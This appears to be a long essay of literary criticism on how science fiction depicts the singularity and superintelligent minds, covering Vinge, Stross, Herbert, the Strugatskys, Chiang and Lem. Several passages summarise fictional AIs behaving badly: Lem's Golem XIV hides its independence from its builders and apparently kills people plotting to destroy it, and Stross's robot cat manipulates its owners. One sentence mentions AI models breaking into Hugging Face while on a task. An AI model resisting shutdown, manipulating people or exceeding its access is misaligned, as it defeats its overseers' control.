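Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) takes place in San Diego in 2025. Doctors cure Robert Gu, a famous poet, after years of Alzheimer's disease. He looks young again but can't use everyday machines. People wear computers in their clothes, and their contact lenses draw images over whatever they look at. A group who like the same fantasy can all see the same street as part of it. Gu goes back to school with teenagers to learn how this works. He has lost his gift for poetry but finds, to his surprise, that he now enjoys machinery.

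Meanwhile, Alfred Vaz, a senior Indian intelligence officer, is secretly developing a way to make people believe whatever he wants. He fears that anyone with a grudge will soon be able to kill millions, and sees mind control as the only protection. He hires a hacker who goes by Rabbit. Rabbit becomes more capable and alarming as the story goes on, and may be an artificial mind, but Vinge never confirms it.

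The setting is easy to follow because Gu knows less about his world than anyone else in it, so other characters have to explain things to him. Vinge also gave this world what he called "ubiquitous law enforcement", in which governments use cheap computing to watch everything. He said he did this to make it believable that the secret police could beat the hackers.

A story that stops short of the singularity can't show the change it has led readers to expect, and the real world soon reaches the year in which it is set. Vinge set his novel about 19 years ahead. According to Reason, many leading authors at the time wouldn't speculate more than 20 years ahead. The real 2025 brought no cure for Alzheimer's, and few people wore computers in their contact lenses. The novel still works as a story about an old man learning to live among people who have left him behind.

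### Skipping over it

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the Singularity itself. Its predecessor, *The Peace War* (1984), introduced the bobble, a mirrored sphere inside which time stops, so people can use it to travel into the future without ageing. Sometime in the 23rd century, everyone who isn't in a bobble disappears. Those who come out later find an empty planet and no explanation. Fifty million years on, about 300 survivors have gathered to restart the human race. Wil Brierson, a detective, has to find out which of them stranded one of the leaders outside the bobbles while the rest jumped ahead. She lived alone for some forty years and left a diary.

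Vinge made his own ignorance of the event part of the plot. None of the characters saw what they call the Extinction, so they argue about it as readers do. One believes that aliens killed everybody. Another, who left later than the rest, remembers people linking their minds and making faster and faster progress, and thinks humanity moved on. The survivors who left later also have much better machines than those who left early, so a reader can see how fast technology was improving just before everyone vanished.

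Brierson solves the murder, but nobody solves the Extinction, and some readers will feel that Vinge left out the more interesting answer. Others supply their own. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) says the missing people fled to "unknown transcendent realms", which is more definite than anything in the novel. The setting also requires everybody to go, because even a few people who stayed awake could have told the others what happened. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, found such a fast and complete disappearance hard to believe, and noted that Vinge had needed it as a plot device.

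### Making it impossible in some places

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge kept both the superior minds and the space opera by changing the laws of nature. He divided the galaxy into regions called the Zones of Thought, which limit how well any brain or machine can think and how fast anything can travel. The limits loosen with distance from the galaxy's centre.

| Zone | Where it lies | What is possible there |
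|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Not even human-level thought |
| Slow Zone | Further out, including Earth | Human minds and ordinary computers, but no travel faster than light |
| Beyond | The outer galaxy | Faster-than-light ships and messages, and thinking machines, all of which work better further out |
| Transcend | Outside the Beyond | Minds with no known upper limit |

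A civilisation that moves into the Transcend can turn itself into a Power, Vinge's term for a superintelligence in these books. People in the Beyond call the study of Powers applied theology. They know a few regularities. For example, most Powers stop communicating within about ten years, but people don't know whether the silent ones have died or lost interest. Powers mostly appear through messages, purchases and agents. Old One, the Power that matters most to the human characters, rebuilds a dead spaceman named Pham Nuwen and uses him to look at the world below.

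The plot starts when human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an archive billions of years old and wake a hostile Power, the Blight. One ship escapes with a cargo of children and something that may stop the Blight, and lands at the bottom of the Beyond on a planet of dog-like creatures who think only in packs. Ravna Bergsndot, a librarian, sets out with Pham to fetch the ship's cargo while civilisations fall to the Blight behind them.

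Vinge called the Zones "a very tunable restriction on progress". An author can decide how clever and how fast everyone is by choosing a place on the map. The chase gets harder as the rescuers descend, because their ship and computers work less and less well. The Blight also gets weaker near the Slow Zone, so people have some chance against it. In the end, Pham uses the device from the archive to push the Slow Zone outwards, which destroys the Blight but also strands or kills a vast number of people who depended on faster-than-light travel.

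Vinge's Zones depend on an invented law that no physicist has reason to believe. Sullivan, who defended much singularity fiction as possible in principle, called them "pretty much magical". A reader who accepts this one impossibility can check the rest of the story against it, and Vinge never rescues his plot by letting a Power act freely in the Slow Zone.

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place thousands of years earlier, entirely in the Slow Zone. Its characters have never heard of the Zones and know only that centuries of work have failed to produce a thinking machine or a faster-than-light ship. The book therefore also works as a story about technology that has stopped improving, as Modis expected. Vinge listed it as an example of a future in which hardware grows exponentially and then levels off. He described signs of this that programmers might notice, including a joke law that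 the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, so each tenfold improvement in computers adds the same small gain. Programming becomes a choice between digging through old code and reinventing it. Pham Nuwen, who also appears in this book, gains secret control of a fleet's systems because he knows what lies in their oldest layers.

Two human fleets in the novel, one of traders and one of slave-owners, arrive at a planet of intelligent spider-like creatures. The fleets fight, wreck their ships and have to wait in orbit until the Spiders develop enough industry to repair them. Without thinking machines, the slave-owners infect people with a virus that makes them obsessed with a single task, then connect them to computers as living components. For authors who want the power of advanced AI without the AI, this is a good example of how the substitute might harm the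 characters.

### Banning it or undoing it

Frank Herbert's *Dune* appeared in 1965, the same year as Good's paper. More than ten thousand years before the story opens, people revolted against thinking machines and made a religious law: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The ban let Herbert write about dukes, duels and poisoned wine in a distant future. It also gave him new kinds of character, such as Mentats, who train themselves to calculate like computers, and the navigators of the Spacing Guild, who take a drug that lets them see a safe path between the stars.

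A law of this kind needs an explanation for why nobody broke it in ten thousand years, when anyone who did would gain a huge advantage. Herbert relied on religious horror and the Guild's interest in keeping its monopoly, and in later books he let some planets cheat. The ban also covers only machines. A sisterhood, the Bene Gesserit, has spent generations breeding for a man with superhuman foresight, and the hero turns out to be that man. In Vinge's terms, people blocked the computer route to a superior mind and reached one through biology. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) includes *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*, a prequel about the war against the machines by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson. The war works better in the original novel, where characters barely remember it.

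Other authors use a disaster to hold technology back. *The Peace War* takes place in 2048. About half a century earlier, the group that controls the bobbles used them to end all wars, seize power and ban most advanced research. Plagues have killed most of the population. People ride horses and farm by hand, while some of them secretly build electronics better than what their rulers have. Vinge told Blaschke that a disaster allows "mixtures and hybrids of technology that are describable", and a horse-drawn cart carrying an advanced computer is one example.

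Disasters are also plausible. Vinge pointed out that manufacturers now put nearly identical chips into almost everything, so one fault or attack could stop all those products at once. He thought people ignore this risk because the chips make goods so cheap. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who can build things without semiconductors, and recommended S. M. Stirling's *Dies the Fire*, a novel in which modern technology stops working overnight.

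But a disaster only delays the problem. The survivors in *The Peace War* are already connecting computers to their brains, and by the sequel, technology has recovered and advanced to the point of the Extinction. An author who wants the world to stay simple for a thousand years will have to destroy it repeatedly, or explain why people don't rebuild.

### Going through it with one family

Charles Stross, a British novelist and former programmer, tried to depict the change itself. *Accelerando* (2005) covers most of the twenty-first century in nine chapters and follows three generations of one unhappy family. In the first chapter, Manfred Macx gives away business ideas and lives on favours. Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, calls him a "venture altruist". A caller who asks him for help escaping human control turns out to be a group of uploaded lobsters, meaning copies of their brains running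 on a computer. Manfred's daughter Amber goes to another star as a copy of herself, and her son grows up among people who have never lived any other way.

Worth's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, a 2004 article in *Popular Science*, reports that Stross started from real research. Biologists in San Diego had simulated 14 neurons from a spiny lobster's digestive system. It took 25 years to understand those neurons and two more to reproduce them electronically, and a human brain has about a hundred billion. Henry Abarbanel, a physicist in the group, approved of Stross's extrapolation and thought that science fiction ought to go ten orders of magnitude beyond what people can do.

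Readers can follow a family quarrel even when the technology around it is strange. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, Amber returns from space to find that the version of her who stayed at home had a son, and that he is suing her for child support. In another scene, three crew members sit in a simulated Amsterdam pub aboard a starship the size of a drink can and argue about when the singularity happened. One says four years ago, another says 2016, and the third says there is no such thing. The argument lets Stross avoid describing the singularity itself, and suggests that people who lived through it might not agree on whether it happened.

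Stross marks the pace of change with a clock: between episodes, the narrator compares human brainpower with the computing power of machines. According to Worth, at the start of the second chapter, the brainpower added by each day's births is nearly level with the computing power added by each day's new processors. By the fourth, the machines have 10,000 times as much as all of humanity. In an online discussion, *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), Stross said he had borrowed the clock from Kurzweil. It lets readers follow the growth in computing power without having to understand what the machines are doing.

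People gradually become irrelevant in the novel. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) picks out its funniest invention, Economics 2.0, a system of trade too complicated for humans that eventually consumes the conscious beings who started it. The machine successors dismantle the inner planets to build more computers, and the family escapes to the edge of the solar system. The robot cat Aineko, which began as Manfred's pet, becomes far cleverer than its owners and turns out to have been manipulating them for years.

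The method makes the stories much harder to follow. Worth quotes an early reader who thought that people would need to overdose on Slashdot, a technology news site, for a month to understand one of them. As the characters copy and alter themselves, it also gets harder to care which of them survives. Vinge said that a fun story about characters "slipping beyond human ken" was nearly impossible, and he called *Accelerando* one of the most interesting attempts. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* describes it as the fullest attempt in science fiction to show what a singularity does to human life. Stross expected the book to be obsolete by the time he finished it.

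### Living under a greater mind

Stross set *Singularity Sky* (2003) after the singularity, with the superintelligence it produced, the Eschaton, still in charge. The Eschaton arises in the twenty-first century so fast that, according to a review in Strange Horizons, people don't notice until it acts. It moves most of humanity to planets scattered across the galaxy and leaves a message that includes the line "I am the Eschaton; I am not your God." The only thing it forbids is using time travel to change its past.

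This motive is simple enough for a reader to follow. The Eschaton grew out of human history, so anyone who altered that history could prevent it from existing. The rule also helps with a physics problem: Stross needed ships that travel faster than light, but in Einstein's theory such ships could, in principle, send messages into their own past. Because the Eschaton enforces the rule, he could have the ships without the paradoxes. In the 2003 discussion, he called the Eschaton a "tap-dance" round the singularity as well as an answer to Einstein.

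The human story is about the New Republic, a repressive empire that has banned most modern technology. An immense travelling civilisation, the Festival, arrives at one of its colonies, drops telephones from the sky and offers people anything they want in exchange for stories and information. Some of them ask for machines that can make anything, and their society collapses within weeks. The Republic sends a war fleet, which Stross modelled on the Russian voyage to Tsushima in 1904–05. Its commanders plan to break the rule slightly and arrive before the enemy can prepare. A human engineer working secretly for the Eschaton sabotages their timing.

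The Eschaton affects everyone's decisions but hardly ever appears, so Stross doesn't have to write its thoughts. It gives the plot a danger the characters can foresee and a boundary they can test. But if a greater mind can settle every important question, what the people do may not matter. In a review also titled *Singularity Sky* (2005), the software developer Tim Bray enjoyed every page of the fleet's adventures but found them "totally irrelevant to the interesting parts". Stross had a related regret, that he hadn't tied his characters' ending to the novel's argument between conservatism and modernity.

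An early draft of Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* failed, and the novel worked better once he added the Festival, a power that doesn't rule. The Kara.Reviews review of the novel finds the Festival more alien than the Eschaton, which at least sometimes explains itself, and compares declaring war on the Festival to declaring war on sleep.

### Whether science fiction went blind

In his article, Worth made the strongest claim that the singularity had hurt the genre. He saw a "crisis of confidence", in which most new books were fantasy, alternate history or space operas so distant that nobody had to explain how their civilisations came about. Only a few writers, including Stross and his friend Cory Doctorow, still tried to imagine the next few decades. Stross told him, "We're staring into a fogbank". Worth also cited the anthropologist Judith Berman, who had surveyed stories published in 1999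 and found many of them nostalgic and wary of new technology.

The article shows that near-future stories had become scarce, but it doesn't show that Vinge's idea was the reason, since a writer can be nostalgic without having heard of the singularity. Stross had already offered another explanation in a 2003 online discussion. He accepted that authors faced a "plausibility horizon", but thought that even someone who believes AI is impossible would find it hard to predict twenty years ahead, because Western culture had become so varied that no single trend described it. Earlier writers had also missed large changes. In the 1970s almost none of them foresaw the personal computer, and Bruce Sterling's admired novel *Schismatrix* never mentions nanotechnology because Drexler hadn't yet published his book on it.

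Others denied that science fiction needs to predict the future. In Slashdot's *Is Science Fiction About The Future Anymore?*, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer argues that it has always been about the present. One commenter on foobsr's *The Singularity Blinds Sci-Fi*, a discussion of Worth's article, pointed out that Asimov never explained how his robots worked. He gave them three rules and wrote good stories about the consequences. This is a fair defence of most science fiction, but not of hard science fiction, whose readers expect the future in the book to be possible.

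Vinge defended that kind of story more modestly. He told Worth that a good one is like a simulation with certain rules, so its readers may recognise the early signs if something similar begins to happen. Preparing readers this way requires several stories. The novelist Karl Schroeder made the same point in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011), which contrasts sets of scenarios with the "default future" that everyone assumes will happen. Vinge had given programmers similar advice in 2005, when he told them not to believe any single grand projection and gave them four futures, only one of which included a singularity.

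### The Mundane manifesto

In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at the Clarion West writing workshop published the Mundane Manifesto, which asked science fiction writers to stay on or near Earth and to do without faster-than-light travel, aliens and other things that science gives little reason to expect. Ryman says in Futurismic's *Geoff Ryman on the origins of Mundane SF* that he had met writers with scientific ideas who could find no place in the field, and that old tropes were driving out new ones.

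Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, answered with ridicule. In *On Mundane SF* (2007), he imagined one of the students as a frustrated admirer of Jane Austen who had taken up science fiction because it was easier to get published. In Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2011), Ryman answered that the movement was about "total social change". He thought people couldn't fly between star systems without their society changing, and that television science fiction disappoints because its makers don't work out those changes.

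He agreed with Vinge that an interstellar empire of unchanged people was unbelievable, but they differed over artificial minds. Stross became one of the manifesto's defenders, and in Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) he lists AI with time travel, aliens and faster-than-light travel as stock props that may never exist. He thought a novel with aliens or faster-than-light starships was about as credible as one with dragons. Fifteen years later, AI no longer belongs on that list in the same way, though superintelligence still might. The manifesto's rules needn't make a book dull. Stross was planning what he called a mundane space opera about "atomic-powered robot mermaids", with robots because human bodies don't suit other planets.

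### The rapture of the nerds

Some critics think the singularity is religion in disguise. Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when God will take the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer on Earth. The novelist Ken MacLeod used the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" in *The Cassini Division* (1998), and critics have quoted it ever since. The resemblance is strongest in *Marooned in Realtime*, where all but a few people vanish. A Slashdot commenter compared such stories to *Left Behind*, a series of Christian novels about people still on Earth after the Rapture.

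In a Locus column (2007), Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse", the end point that believers in progress need because improvement can't go on for ever. He described Vinge's version as the moment when people upload their minds into software. Uploading is common in the fiction but isn't among Vinge's four routes, so Doctorow's criticism fits many novels better than it fits Vinge's essay. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, accepted part of the comparison. Broderick (2012) suggests that the change might be "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both", where Parousia means the second coming of Christ.

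Vinge rejected any religious use of the idea, telling Blaschke that working it into religion before the event would only put old claims in new clothing, and that "Religious claims do not need new clothing." Commenters in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion on the website GreaterWrong, argued that critics who think the singularity is improbable should give the arguments against it instead of calling its believers people of faith. That is right as far as it goes, since an idea can resemble a religious one and still be true. The resemblance may explain only why people like the idea.

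The comparison is still useful to a writer because the Rapture supplies details that the argument for the singularity doesn't. Nothing in Good's or Vinge's reasoning requires the change to take everyone in one day, reward believers or make those who leave happy. MacLeod played with the comparison. As Sullivan notes, his nerds turn out to be right, since their uploaded minds really are conscious, but the heroine destroys the ones living on Jupiter with comets. Another reader in Sullivan's discussion asked why such superior beings had left themselves open to such a crude attack. Stross and Doctorow later took the title of their novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) from MacLeod's joke. In it, a bad-tempered Welshman who trusts no machine more complicated than his bicycle has to serve on a jury that judges new technology sent down by the minds in orbit.

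### Stross's doubts

After *Accelerando*, readers wrote to Stross assuming he expected the singularity soon and looked forward to it. In June 2011 he published the essay "Three arguments against the singularity" to correct them. Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quotes his complaint that they took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He admitted he couldn't prove there would be no singularity, but he expected neither a fast take-off nor a slow one. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his alternative, a world of "increasingly solicitous machines" that respond to our needs.

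His main argument was that few customers need a machine with desires of its own, so companies would build AI that treats its user's needs as its own. Such an AI, according to the passages in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, would be no more likely to redesign itself with new motives than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away. He also expected bitter religious opposition to uploading, and thought nobody could test the claim that we already live in a simulation.

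Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity, replied that "WE want AIs" that try to improve themselves, and that if one country stopped the work, its supporters would move to another. The New Atlantis quoted him with alarm and compared him to a James Bond villain. But his reply was a good one, because Stross's argument fails if even one capable group wants what most customers don't. Sterling had raised a similar doubt in 2004. According to a commenter on *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), his main point was that the theory assumes a great many people and institutions let the singularity happen.

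Since then, Anissimov has been closer to right about what people would try to build. OpenAI has set a date for an AI that does research, and METR has measured how much AI speeds up AI development at Anthropic. Stross was right about machines that attend to people's needs, which hundreds of millions of people now use. Even the models that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a task people gave them, so they aren't a clear case of the self-willed machine he thought unlikely.

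Charles Stross's views changed less than his readers supposed. In the 2003 discussion, he had said that he sympathised with the extropians but didn't accept their whole programme, and that *Singularity Sky* was "not very" plausible. He mainly changed what he worried about. He later said, according to The Space Review, that he feared AI less as a master than as a tool that people would use "to take away our agency". In November 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, he complained that rich technologists had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Science fiction authors, he wrote, are entertainers, not futurists. Vinge could not have made that excuse, because he had put dates on his singularity and asked engineers to take them seriously.

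## Showing a superior mind from outside

Most authors who put a mind better than their own into a story never write its thoughts. They show what it does and how people cope, so the reader knows no more about its reasons than the characters do. This matches what an outsider can know about such a mind. By Vinge's Principle, nobody can predict exactly what a better mind will do, but people may know what it wants and can see whether it gets it, just as a passenger can't predict the driver's turns but expects to reach the airport.

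### Vinge's list

Drawing on Campbell's rejection letter, Vinge advised writers in *True Names and Other Dangers* to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. He added an option that Campbell had not mentioned to him, a superman who has gone senile, which he had enjoyed in an episode of *Quark*, an American television comedy about a spaceship that collects rubbish.

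Each option reduces how much superior thinking the author has to write. A mind kept offstage has no lines. A child may learn faster than any adult but hasn't had time to learn much. A mind in disguise has to talk like everyone else, and a senile one has declined to the author's level or below it. Vinge told Blaschke that readers of hard science fiction can often spot what an author has added to keep the story intelligible, such as superhuman minds "forcibly held offstage". Vinge himself kept the Powers offstage in *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

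His example of disguise was Campbell's story "The Idealists". His example of superior children was *Children of the Atom* (1953) by the American writer Wilmar Shiras, which also uses disguise. Although Campbell later told Vinge that nobody could write a superman, he had published the book's first part, "In Hiding", in *Astounding* in November 1948. Worlds Without End's *Reading the Pulps 10* quotes him saying that he bought it at once and that readers liked it as much as Heinlein's first story.

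In "In Hiding", a teacher has a hunch about Timothy Paul, a quiet boy of thirteen, and sends him to a psychiatrist, Peter Welles. Tim's gifts have always got him into trouble, so he holds his work down to his classmates' level (Variety SF, 2008). Welles slowly wins his trust and finds that he has a secret career as an author under several pseudonyms. According to EBSCO's *Children of the Atom by Wilmar H. Shiras*, Welles traces the boy's intelligence to an accident at an atomic plant where his parents worked, and the two look for other children like him and gather many in a school.

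Shiras keeps the reader with Welles, who learns about Tim's mind from its results. She doesn't have to show how Tim thinks up what he writes, only that editors accept it. Tim's disguise also gives him a good reason to talk like a polite, clever schoolboy, and any child could share his goal of avoiding attention. But Shiras can't reuse the disguise in a school full of geniuses, where nobody needs to hide and she has to write their conversations.

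The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Children in SF* links the popularity of stories about children with superior minds to writers' fascination with innocence and potential. Potential is more useful to an author, because a child can show promise of a great mind that the author doesn't yet have to portray. The cause of the child's intelligence matters less. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Short Story Reviews* (2022) finds only vague references to radiation in the stories it covers but praises their sympathetic adults, who are missing from other tales of mutant children.

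James Wallace Harris, who writes the blog Classics of Science Fiction, called Campbell's verdict on Vinge silly because science fiction is full of superhumans. But his examples fit Vinge's advice better than he suggests. Nancy Kress's characters in *Beggars in Spain* do without sleep, and any author can imagine having the extra hours to work. Arthur C. Clarke's new humans in *Childhood's End* are, as Harris admits, almost impossible to imagine, and Clarke shows them through the eyes of an ordinary man. Harris's better argument is that although we can't imagine being a dog, we can study its senses and work out what it perceives, and a dog may notice things about us that we don't. A witness to a superior mind might likewise notice something about it that the mind itself has missed.

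### Showing what it leaves behind

In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by the Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the superior minds are aliens who visited Earth briefly and left before the story opens, without speaking to anyone. The places where they landed, called Zones, are full of lethal traps and inexplicable objects. An international institute studies the objects, and smugglers known as stalkers steal them. Redrick Schuhart, the hero, has done both jobs by the age of 23.

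The first alien object in *Roadside Picnic* is an "empty", two copper discs the size of saucers, about eighteen inches apart, with nothing between them. People can put a hand through the gap, but nobody has managed to push the discs together or pull them apart. Schuhart complains that they weigh fourteen pounds each and are hard to describe because they look too simple. His boss has spent nearly a year studying them, wants to dissolve one in acid or crush it in a press, and has made himself ill with the effort. The Strugatskys describe precisely how the object behaves but don't explain what it is for. Schuhart calls it puzzling and even mysterious, but the reader believes him because of the measurements and behaviour he describes.

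Much later, Valentine Pillman, a physicist with a Nobel Prize, gets drunk in a bar and sorts the finds into groups. Some are useful, such as batteries that never run down and reproduce by dividing. He compares the scientists who use them to a laboratory monkey that presses a red button for a banana and a white one for an orange but has no idea how to get fruit without buttons. Other finds are useless but have overturned established theories, such as black beads that give back light after a delay and at a lower frequency. The last group exists only in rumour and includes a machine that grants wishes.

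The title of *Roadside Picnic* comes from Pillman's guess about the aliens' visit. He compares it to some young people driving into a meadow, spending the night there and leaving behind spark plugs, apple cores, an oil spill and a penknife. In the morning, the animals that watched them in terror come out and look at what remains. On this theory, the aliens came for reasons that had nothing to do with us and may not have noticed us.

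The outsiders here know less than the passenger on the way to the airport, because they see effects but don't know the goal. Readers still believe the aliens are far ahead, because the batteries break the laws of physics. In her foreword to the 2012 translation, Ursula K. Le Guin connects the book with Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, another novel about people who fail to understand something alien. She also praises the Strugatskys for choosing ordinary characters instead of brilliant ones.

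Their choice lets them show the aliens' power through its effects on a family in an ordinary flat. When a friend calls on the Schuharts, Redrick's wife takes him into the kitchen because a dead man whom the Zone has brought back is sitting at the living room table. The Schuharts' daughter, whom the Zone has also changed, doesn't seem to recognise the friend. The family has adjusted to both of them and offers the friend a drink.

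### Showing people who can only interpret

The American writer Ted Chiang put all of human science in the position of those researchers. His one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), printed in the journal *Nature*, takes the form of an editorial from a journal of the future. Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews* records that Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection. The first title echoes a woman in the Gospel of Matthew who says that even dogs eat the crumbs from their masters' table, so it gives Chiang's scientists the same place that Vinge gave us.

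In the story, doctors can alter an embryo so that it grows into a "metahuman", whose brain can exchange knowledge directly through digital neural transfer. Metahumans now do all the original research and publish it by this method, with translations into human language that baffle even the cleverest people. No human has submitted an original result to the journal in 25 years.

Human scientists have therefore taken up hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts. Some decipher the translations, and a recent experiment has confirmed one reading of a ten-year-old paper on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them. A third group watches metahuman laboratories from a distance and argues about the neutrinos coming from a huge particle collider under the Gobi Desert. They observe the neutrinos with a portable detector, another metahuman device that no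 human understands.

Chiang doesn't have to invent a superhuman discovery, because the editor couldn't explain one anyway. The outcomes are clear because the devices work. The metahumans' goals are only partly known. They do research, bring people many benefits and show no sign of competing with them, but the story never gives their reasons.

Chiang also lets the reader notice what the editor passes over. The editor mentions that parents of a metahuman child must either let the child grow incomprehensible to them or deprive it of its own culture. Almost nobody now chooses the treatment, which he sees as good news for the survival of human culture. He also reports an insulting comparison of human researchers to Native Americans who research how to smelt bronze when European steel tools are on sale, and answers that nobody is trying to displace people this time. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists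 and Their Discoveries*, read Chiang's fiction as a response to colonialism, and this passage supports their reading. The editor's best argument is that metahumans may overlook things people need, such as a way for adults to upgrade their minds gradually, but he gives no evidence that this is possible.

4 gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on a physics blog, describes this kind of science as oddly familiar, and not only because of machine learning. It has become more familiar now that mathematicians use AI to turn OpenAI's proofs into something they can read. An editorial can do without characters for one page, but a novel written like this would need somebody for readers to care about.

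### Letting it talk down to us

Lem, a Polish novelist and essayist, took the risk of letting the machine speak at length. The last part of his *Imaginary Magnitude* is written as a book of lectures by a computer called Golem XIV. In the story, the Pentagon has spent $276 billion building ever better military strategists, which lose interest in war as they improve. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Golem XIV announces that it doesn't care whether America stays supreme, and the Pentagon lends it permanently to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Honest Annie, a still more powerful machine, stops answering anyone after nine months of education.

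Golem begins its first lecture by telling an audience of scholars that they have only recently come down from the trees. It says it will use images and parables because people need them, though it doesn't need any itself, having learned about stones and water by calculation. It promises three views of humanity and says it cannot state the third concisely. In the last lecture it apologises for its preacher's manner, saying "A symphony cannot be played on a comb." It argues that when the gap between two minds grows large enough, the stronger can no longer tell the weaker anything that matters to it. The stronger mind knows how much each simplification destroys, and would rather say nothing.

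This is a clever solution to Campbell's problem. Lem's writing is limited by his own ability, but Golem has told us that it is simplifying, so the reader takes any ordinary sentence as a concession. Lem supports this with the university's instructions for visitors, which explain that the dials above the moderator's chair show how much of Golem is attending to the discussion, usually between a tenth and a hundredth.

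The same excuse would cover a dull lecture, so the ideas still have to be good. Golem's main idea is that human intelligence makes up for missing instincts. Evolution took away the instincts that tell other animals what to do, so people had to invent cultures to replace them, and the cultures worked only as long as people thought they came from gods. The idea is striking, but the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen had described humans as short of instinct in 1940, and Golem admits that parts of its case are familiar. In Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, Lem says that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of humanity are his own, expressed with more pathos, but that he doesn't share its contempt for human emotion. The lectures sound like a very intelligent person at his most confident, and the sense of a greater mind comes mainly from what Golem says it is leaving out and from the silence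 of Honest Annie.

Outsiders learn more about the superior mind in Lem's *Golem XIV* than in the other works. They find out that Golem wants knowledge, since curiosity is the one trait it shares with people, and they hear simplified versions of some of its reasons, which they cannot check. In *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, Borkowski asks whether old forms such as the lecture and the sermon, though imperfect, might be the best available way for such a mind to address us. These forms suit a story poorly because nobody can argue with the speaker on equal terms, and Lem hardly tries to make the lectures dramatic.

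### Putting a witness in between

The drama in *Golem XIV* comes from the people who introduce the lectures and comment on them afterward. Irving Creve, a scientist who has worked with Golem for years, writes the foreword. He is grateful to Golem and attached to it, though he knows that it cares little for either feeling. A defender of the Pentagon follows with a hostile introduction, complaining that Golem hid its growing independence from its builders. Creve's colleague Richard Popp believes that Golem has no interest in people because it can learn nothing essential from them. Creve thinks that it is interested in the species but not in individuals. Readers can form a third opinion, and none of the three has to be right.

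Popp's afterword describes how Golem ended. One night at ten past two, the power consumption in both machines' buildings rose briefly and then stopped. Golem never spoke again. Journalists wrote of suicide, and some witnesses claimed to have seen lights rising from the roof. Popp dismisses these accounts and gives the electricity meter readings, and this care over the little he knows makes the rest believable.

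He also tells how a group of conspirators tried to blow up the machines. The brakes jammed on their truck, and then a radio transmitter failed. Two conspirators fell ill with meningitis, a fire caught their replacements, and an explosion killed four more. One of the plotters, a young physicist, concluded that these were not ordinary accidents, since they were getting more violent and happening further from the institute. The reader can guess that something wanted to survive, and can see that it succeeded, but never learns how.

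A witness's failure to understand a superior mind means little unless the witness is competent. When Pillman admits that he has equations for the Zone's gravity traps but no idea how to interpret them, he shows how far behind we are. The professional commentators in Seoul did the same when they took AlphaGo's best move for a mistake. Foolish witnesses make a mind less impressive, because it only needs to be cleverer than they are. Dr Watson, the most famous witness in fiction, has an easier job because Sherlock Holmes explains his reasoning at the end of each case, which a mind beyond our understanding could not do.

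### How it goes wrong

A superior mind shown from outside is easy to fake. An author who hasn't decided what the mind wants can make it do something strange whenever the story slows and call the act inscrutable. Readers eventually notice that the strange acts lead nowhere. Such a mind is like RandomBlue, whose random chess moves are as surprising as Deep Blue's but lose the game. If a mind is superior, some of its strange acts should later turn out to have served its goals, so that readers realise they had missed something.

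An author who has no other way to rescue the characters can have a superior mind do it. Greek playwrights lowered a god on to the stage by crane to settle the plot, and a superintelligence works even better, because nobody can object that it lacks the power. But if it can settle everything, the characters' choices stop mattering. Vinge came close to this problem with the device that destroys the Blight in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The ending still works because readers have spent the whole book following people who are trying to reach the device, and because so many die when it is used.

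The reverse failure is an all-powerful mind that loses for no good reason. In "The Changeling", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, a space probe that has killed billions destroys itself when Captain Kirk points out that it has made a mistake. A mind that powerful should already have considered that it could make one. MacLeod's uploaded minds on Jupiter, whom the heroine destroys with comets, drew a similar complaint.

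Superior minds can lose, as AlphaGo once did to Lee Sedol, and an author may choose to tell the story of the weaker side's one win. But readers need to see the superior mind's weakness before it decides anything, as they do with the Blight, which grows feebler towards the Slow Zone. They also need to see the superior mind trying to guard against that weakness.

### Telling an earned mystery from an evasion

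An author may leave something unexplained because the characters couldn't find out, or because the author has no answer and hopes nobody will ask. A reader can usually tell which by checking who in the story could know the answer and whether they have tried to find it. If a detective never asks the obvious question, or a narrator who knows the answer skips it, the author is avoiding the explanation. A reader can also check whether the clues rule anything out, because in a real mystery they make some explanations less plausible than others. If the plot would collapse once the answer was given, the author probably left it out to hide a flaw in the plot.

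*Roadside Picnic* does well on the first question. The institute has studied the Zones for two decades and publishes articles about the empties in every issue of its reports, and Pillman can list what the institute has failed to learn.

The clues also rule out some explanations. The Zone has no radiation, so radiation can't explain why stalkers' children are born changed. When people who lived in the town beside the Zone during the visit move away, accidents and disasters multiply wherever they settle, but this doesn't happen with people who came to the town later. One theory holds that the aliens left samples of their technology for us to study, but it doesn't easily explain the slime that killed 35 people in a laboratory.

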